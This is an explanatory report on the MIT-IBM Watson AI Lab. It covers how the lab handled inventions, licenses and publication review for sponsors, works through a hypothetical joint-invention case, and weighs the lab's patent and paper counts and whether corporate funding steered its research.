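The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab later included rights to inventions in its pitch to companies. In its 2021–22 report, the lab wrote that scientists from the two sides "co-conceive, co-publish, and co-patent" their work. Members could receive licenses to selected intellectual property (legal rights in inventions, software and other creations) and co-author pieces for conferences and the press.

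The partners have not said who selected the inventions, whether a license could be exclusive, whether it covered only the member's own industry, or what it cost. It is also unclear how long IBM or a member could review a paper before the researchers submitted it.

There is also little evidence on the start-up promise. The lab's 2023–24 report describes a competition for generative AI start-up ideas that the lab ran with MIT's entrepreneurship center. More than 100 teams of students and postdocs entered. But the lab did not say whether any team used its inventions, and the lifetime totals that MIT published in 2026 don't include a count of companies founded.

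### MIT's usual terms for sponsors

MIT's general rules for sponsored research are the best available guide to what the lab's agreements contained, but they are only a default. *Developing Industry-Sponsored Research Agreements* (2022), an MIT presentation for researchers, describes how staff draft a customized agreement for each sponsor, sometimes with limited or expanded rights. A sponsor as large as IBM could presumably negotiate harder than most. The partners also signed their agreement in 2017, before MIT issued its current rules.

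MIT's policy *13.1 Intellectual Property*, last updated in January 2023, gives MIT ownership of the inventions and software that researchers create with money it administers, including sponsors' money. Students keep the copyright in their theses, but MIT generally owns any patentable invention or software described in them. Researchers must promptly disclose whatever MIT owns to its Technology Licensing Office, which handles patents and licenses.

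Millar-Nicholson (2024), executive director of MIT's Technology Licensing Office, told research administrators in *MIT TLO and Intellectual Property* that industry sponsors have the right to request an exclusive or non-exclusive commercial license to the results of the research they sponsor.

According to MIT CSAIL's *Intellectual Property and Sponsored Research*, a sponsor can choose a free, non-exclusive license to use software that the agreement lists as a deliverable, including for commercial purposes. However, MIT and a sponsor cannot set patent royalties in advance, because US tax regulations require royalties to reflect fair market value when the patent becomes available. Even a copy of the lab's founding agreement would therefore probably not show what IBM or a member had to pay for a particular MIT patent.

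Sponsors usually get to review manuscripts before publication, according to a guide to university-industry agreements from the National Academies Press. One reason is that in most countries outside the United States, researchers who describe an invention in public before applying for a patent lose the chance to get one. In the United States, they have 12 months after publication to apply. The MIT Technology Licensing Office's *Guide to the Ownership, Distribution, and Commercial Development of MIT Technology* (2019) allows publication to be delayed only for the "minimal period necessary" to define and protect the parties' rights, but does not give a number of days.

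MIT also limits sponsors' control over research. MIT's *14.1 Research Policy and Research Support* rules out clauses that would jeopardize its research environment, except in rare cases. In the 2022 presentation, MIT told researchers that companies could not hire them to complete a predetermined task. The PI directs the research and does not guarantee a particular result.

### A joint invention, step by step

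Suppose an IBM scientist and a doctoral student paid from a lab award invent a way to predict pump failures from sensor data. They are working on a project for a corporate member, a gas company, but the method would work equally well in refineries and water plants.

MIT would own the student's share, because it administers the award. Who owns the IBM scientist's share depends on what the scientist signed. Employees who do research at MIT under their company's sponsorship sign MIT's *Inventions and Proprietary Information Agreement for Visitors and Research Affiliate Appointments* (2023), which assigns the resulting rights jointly to their employer and MIT. An IBM scientist who never became an official visitor might instead assign everything to IBM. Either way, MIT and IBM would own the pump invention together. But if the IBM scientist had made it alone, whether MIT owned any of it could depend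 on which agreement the scientist had signed. It is not known whether the lab's IBM staff signed MIT's form.

The student would then report the invention to the licensing office. Under the visitor agreement, the two owners work out a joint invention agreement, and MIT leads on patents and licensing unless they agree otherwise. Law Insider's *Common use of Joint Inventions Clause in Contracts* reproduces an example clause used in ten research agreements. Under it, MIT has the first right to apply for a patent in both names, and the owners split the costs equally. If one declines to pay, the other can take over at its own expense, but both names stay on the patent. IBM has long experience with patents and may have negotiated the lead for itself, but the lab's terms are not public.

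The student wants to submit a paper to a conference. Under MIT's usual terms, the student might have to wait briefly while the licensing office prepares a patent application. It is not known how long IBM had to review the lab's papers, whether the gas company got its own review, or whether it could insist on removing its sensor data. MIT's research agreements normally cover a sponsor's confidential data, so the student might be free to publish the method but not the data that other researchers would need to reproduce the result.

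Licensing could set the gas company's interests against IBM's. According to the guide from the National Academies Press, joint owners can each use and license an invention without the other's permission unless they have agreed otherwise. So IBM could sell the method to the gas company's rivals. The gas company paid for the project but invented nothing, so it would own no part of the patent and would need a license. Both owners would have to cooperate to grant it an exclusive license.

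The lab offered members licenses only to selected inventions, so the company might not have been entitled to a license to this one. It is also unknown whether a member could get exclusive rights for its own industry, in this case gas plants, while the owners licensed the method to refineries. If one of the company's employees had helped invent the method, the company might have become a third owner.

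Suppose MIT receives $100,000 in license payments. Under the formula Millar-Nicholson described, MIT first takes a 15% administrative fee and recovers its patent costs. If those costs were $25,000, $60,000 would be left. If MIT owed half of that to IBM as joint owner, the student, as the only MIT inventor, would receive a third of the remaining $30,000, or $10,000. But the lab's agreement may have divided the money differently, or let each owner keep what it earned from its own licenses.

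If the student started a company, it would need a license from MIT, and IBM could still use the invention or license it to a competitor. MIT can also return an invention to its inventors if they ask, but only when this is consistent with its obligations to others, including sponsors. The 2017 promise to encourage start-ups would be much more useful to founders if IBM had agreed not to exercise its rights in such cases, but neither partner has said that it did.

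### Patents and papers

The published totals rose throughout the lab's life, but MIT and the lab changed what they counted.

| Date | Patents | Peer-reviewed papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | 30 "submitted" | over 130, jointly written |
| 2023–24 report | not given | 812 at six conferences and publishers |
| October 2025 | 54 disclosures | not given |
| April 2026 | 61 disclosures | over 1,500 |

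A disclosure is only a report of an invention. According to the MIT Technology Licensing Office, MIT normally does not seek patents on inventions with little commercial appeal unless the sponsor asks. The number of granted patents, which neither partner has published, could therefore be well below 61. It is also unclear whether the 61 disclosures include inventions that IBM handled alone.

In 2021 MIT wrote that the lab had "submitted 30 patents", 14 of them in AY2021, which may have meant disclosures or patent applications. If MIT meant disclosures, the lab added 31 more in almost five years, or six to seven a year, less than half the AY2021 rate. If it meant applications, the lab would already have had more than 30 disclosures by then, since some never lead to an application, and the slowdown was probably greater.

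The number of active projects also fell, which may explain part of the slowdown. A shift toward open-source software may explain some of the rest, since a company has less reason to pay for a patent on a method it gives away. In the 2023–24 report, the lab's directors stressed its contributions to Granite, IBM's family of open-source AI models.

The paper counts, by contrast, rose implausibly fast. Going from 130 to 1,500 would have taken about 285 new papers a year, but the lab's researchers had produced only 30 joint papers in AY2021. Joint output is unlikely to have increased more than ninefold while the lab ran fewer projects. More likely, the first count covered only papers with both MIT and IBM authors, and the later one covers every paper from a funded project. The 2023–24 figure of 812, the sum of the lab's counts for five AI conferences and the engineering society IEEE, suggests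 that the lab was already using the broader definition by then.

By October 2025, MIT counted more than 128,000 citations of the lab's papers and an h-index of 162, which means that 162 of the papers had at least 162 citations each. This is good evidence that the lab kept its promise to publish, but IBM or a member could still have delayed some papers or kept some results private.

### Who sets the research agenda

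A company can influence academic research by choosing which questions to fund, even if it never blocks a paper. Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) compared the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. It examined computer science faculty at four universities, including MIT, and found that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding was known had received money from large technology companies. The researchers argued that this money can affect which questions scientists choose, but their count does not measure how much it changed anyone's research.

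Most of the lab's 2025 portfolio was aimed at IBM, corporate members or real-world applications. It is unclear how far the research was built around the sponsors, because real-world applications is a broad category. MIT included large language models and AI hardware in it, which would cover a good deal of AI research anywhere. MIT did not give separate figures for IBM and the members.

IBM benefited from the lab's research. Cox told MIT that it had influenced IBM's market strategy and that its impact on the company's language models "cannot be overstated." For example, Song Han of MIT and Chuang Gan of IBM developed ways to compress language models by storing each number in just 4 bits. The lab reported that in one case this cut memory use to a quarter and tripled the model's speed. One application uses a Granite model to translate programs into Java from Cobol, an old language that many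 banks and governments still use.

That application suits IBM's customers very well. But Han and Gan had already been shrinking vision models to fit on phones and tiny processors, so language models were a natural next scientific step. Smaller models also help anyone who cannot afford the most powerful hardware. Han and Gan could have done the same research without IBM's product plans, so the result alone does not show whether those plans influenced it.

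Members' projects come closer to the limits that MIT sets. Members could steer projects toward their own needs, but under MIT's general rules the principal investigator directs the research. These arrangements are compatible if the company brings the problem and the investigator decides how to study it, but they would conflict if the company could also reject a line of work that the investigator wanted to pursue. The lab has not explained what happened when companies and investigators disagreed.

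The lab also funded work with no obvious commercial purpose for IBM. One team is combining satellite and camera images with sound recordings to track wildlife, beginning in east Africa. Another studied the economics of automating jobs that involve computer vision. It found more than 400 tasks that AI might take over, but automating most of them was not yet worth the cost. The lab publicized this result in its 2023–24 report, even though it was not very helpful to a company selling AI.

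The lab's work on robustness and trustworthy AI is some further evidence of its independence. According to MIT, the lab funded a project in AY2021 on whether decisions based on privacy-protected data are fair. Ching-Yun Ko, the former intern who later joined IBM, studied randomized smoothing, which makes a model harder to fool by adding random noise to its inputs, and found that it also made the model significantly less fair across the classes it was sorting. Maohao Shen, another student, developed a method for adjusting a language model's confidence in its answers, and IBM has used the method in developing its own models.

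These projects show that the lab paid researchers to look for weaknesses in AI methods and let them report what they found. But IBM sells AI to businesses that need it to be reliable, so it had good commercial reasons to support this research. Studies critical of IBM's own products would be stronger evidence of the researchers' independence, but the lab's 2021–22 and 2023–24 reports include no obvious example.

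The case for the lab is that each side provides what the other lacks. IBM and the members bring computing power and practical problems, and MIT brings students and a longer view. Oliva told MIT that the lab was "uniquely positioned to identify the 'right' problems to solve". MIT also argued for joint labs by citing a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which wrote that companies focus more on the short term and that academics should provide "independent advice and interpretations" of industry's results. The panel's call for independent advice is also an argument for keeping some AI researchers free of company money.

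The lab has its strongest evidence on publication and computing. Its claim to offer long-term support is weaker, given its later one-year awards.

Critics can point to IBM's role in choosing projects and to the many projects that fed into its products, but they have no public example of IBM suppressing a paper or forcing a professor to change topic. A comparison of professors' work before and after the lab funded them, or a list of the proposals it turned down, would be better evidence of whether the lab favored research useful to IBM.
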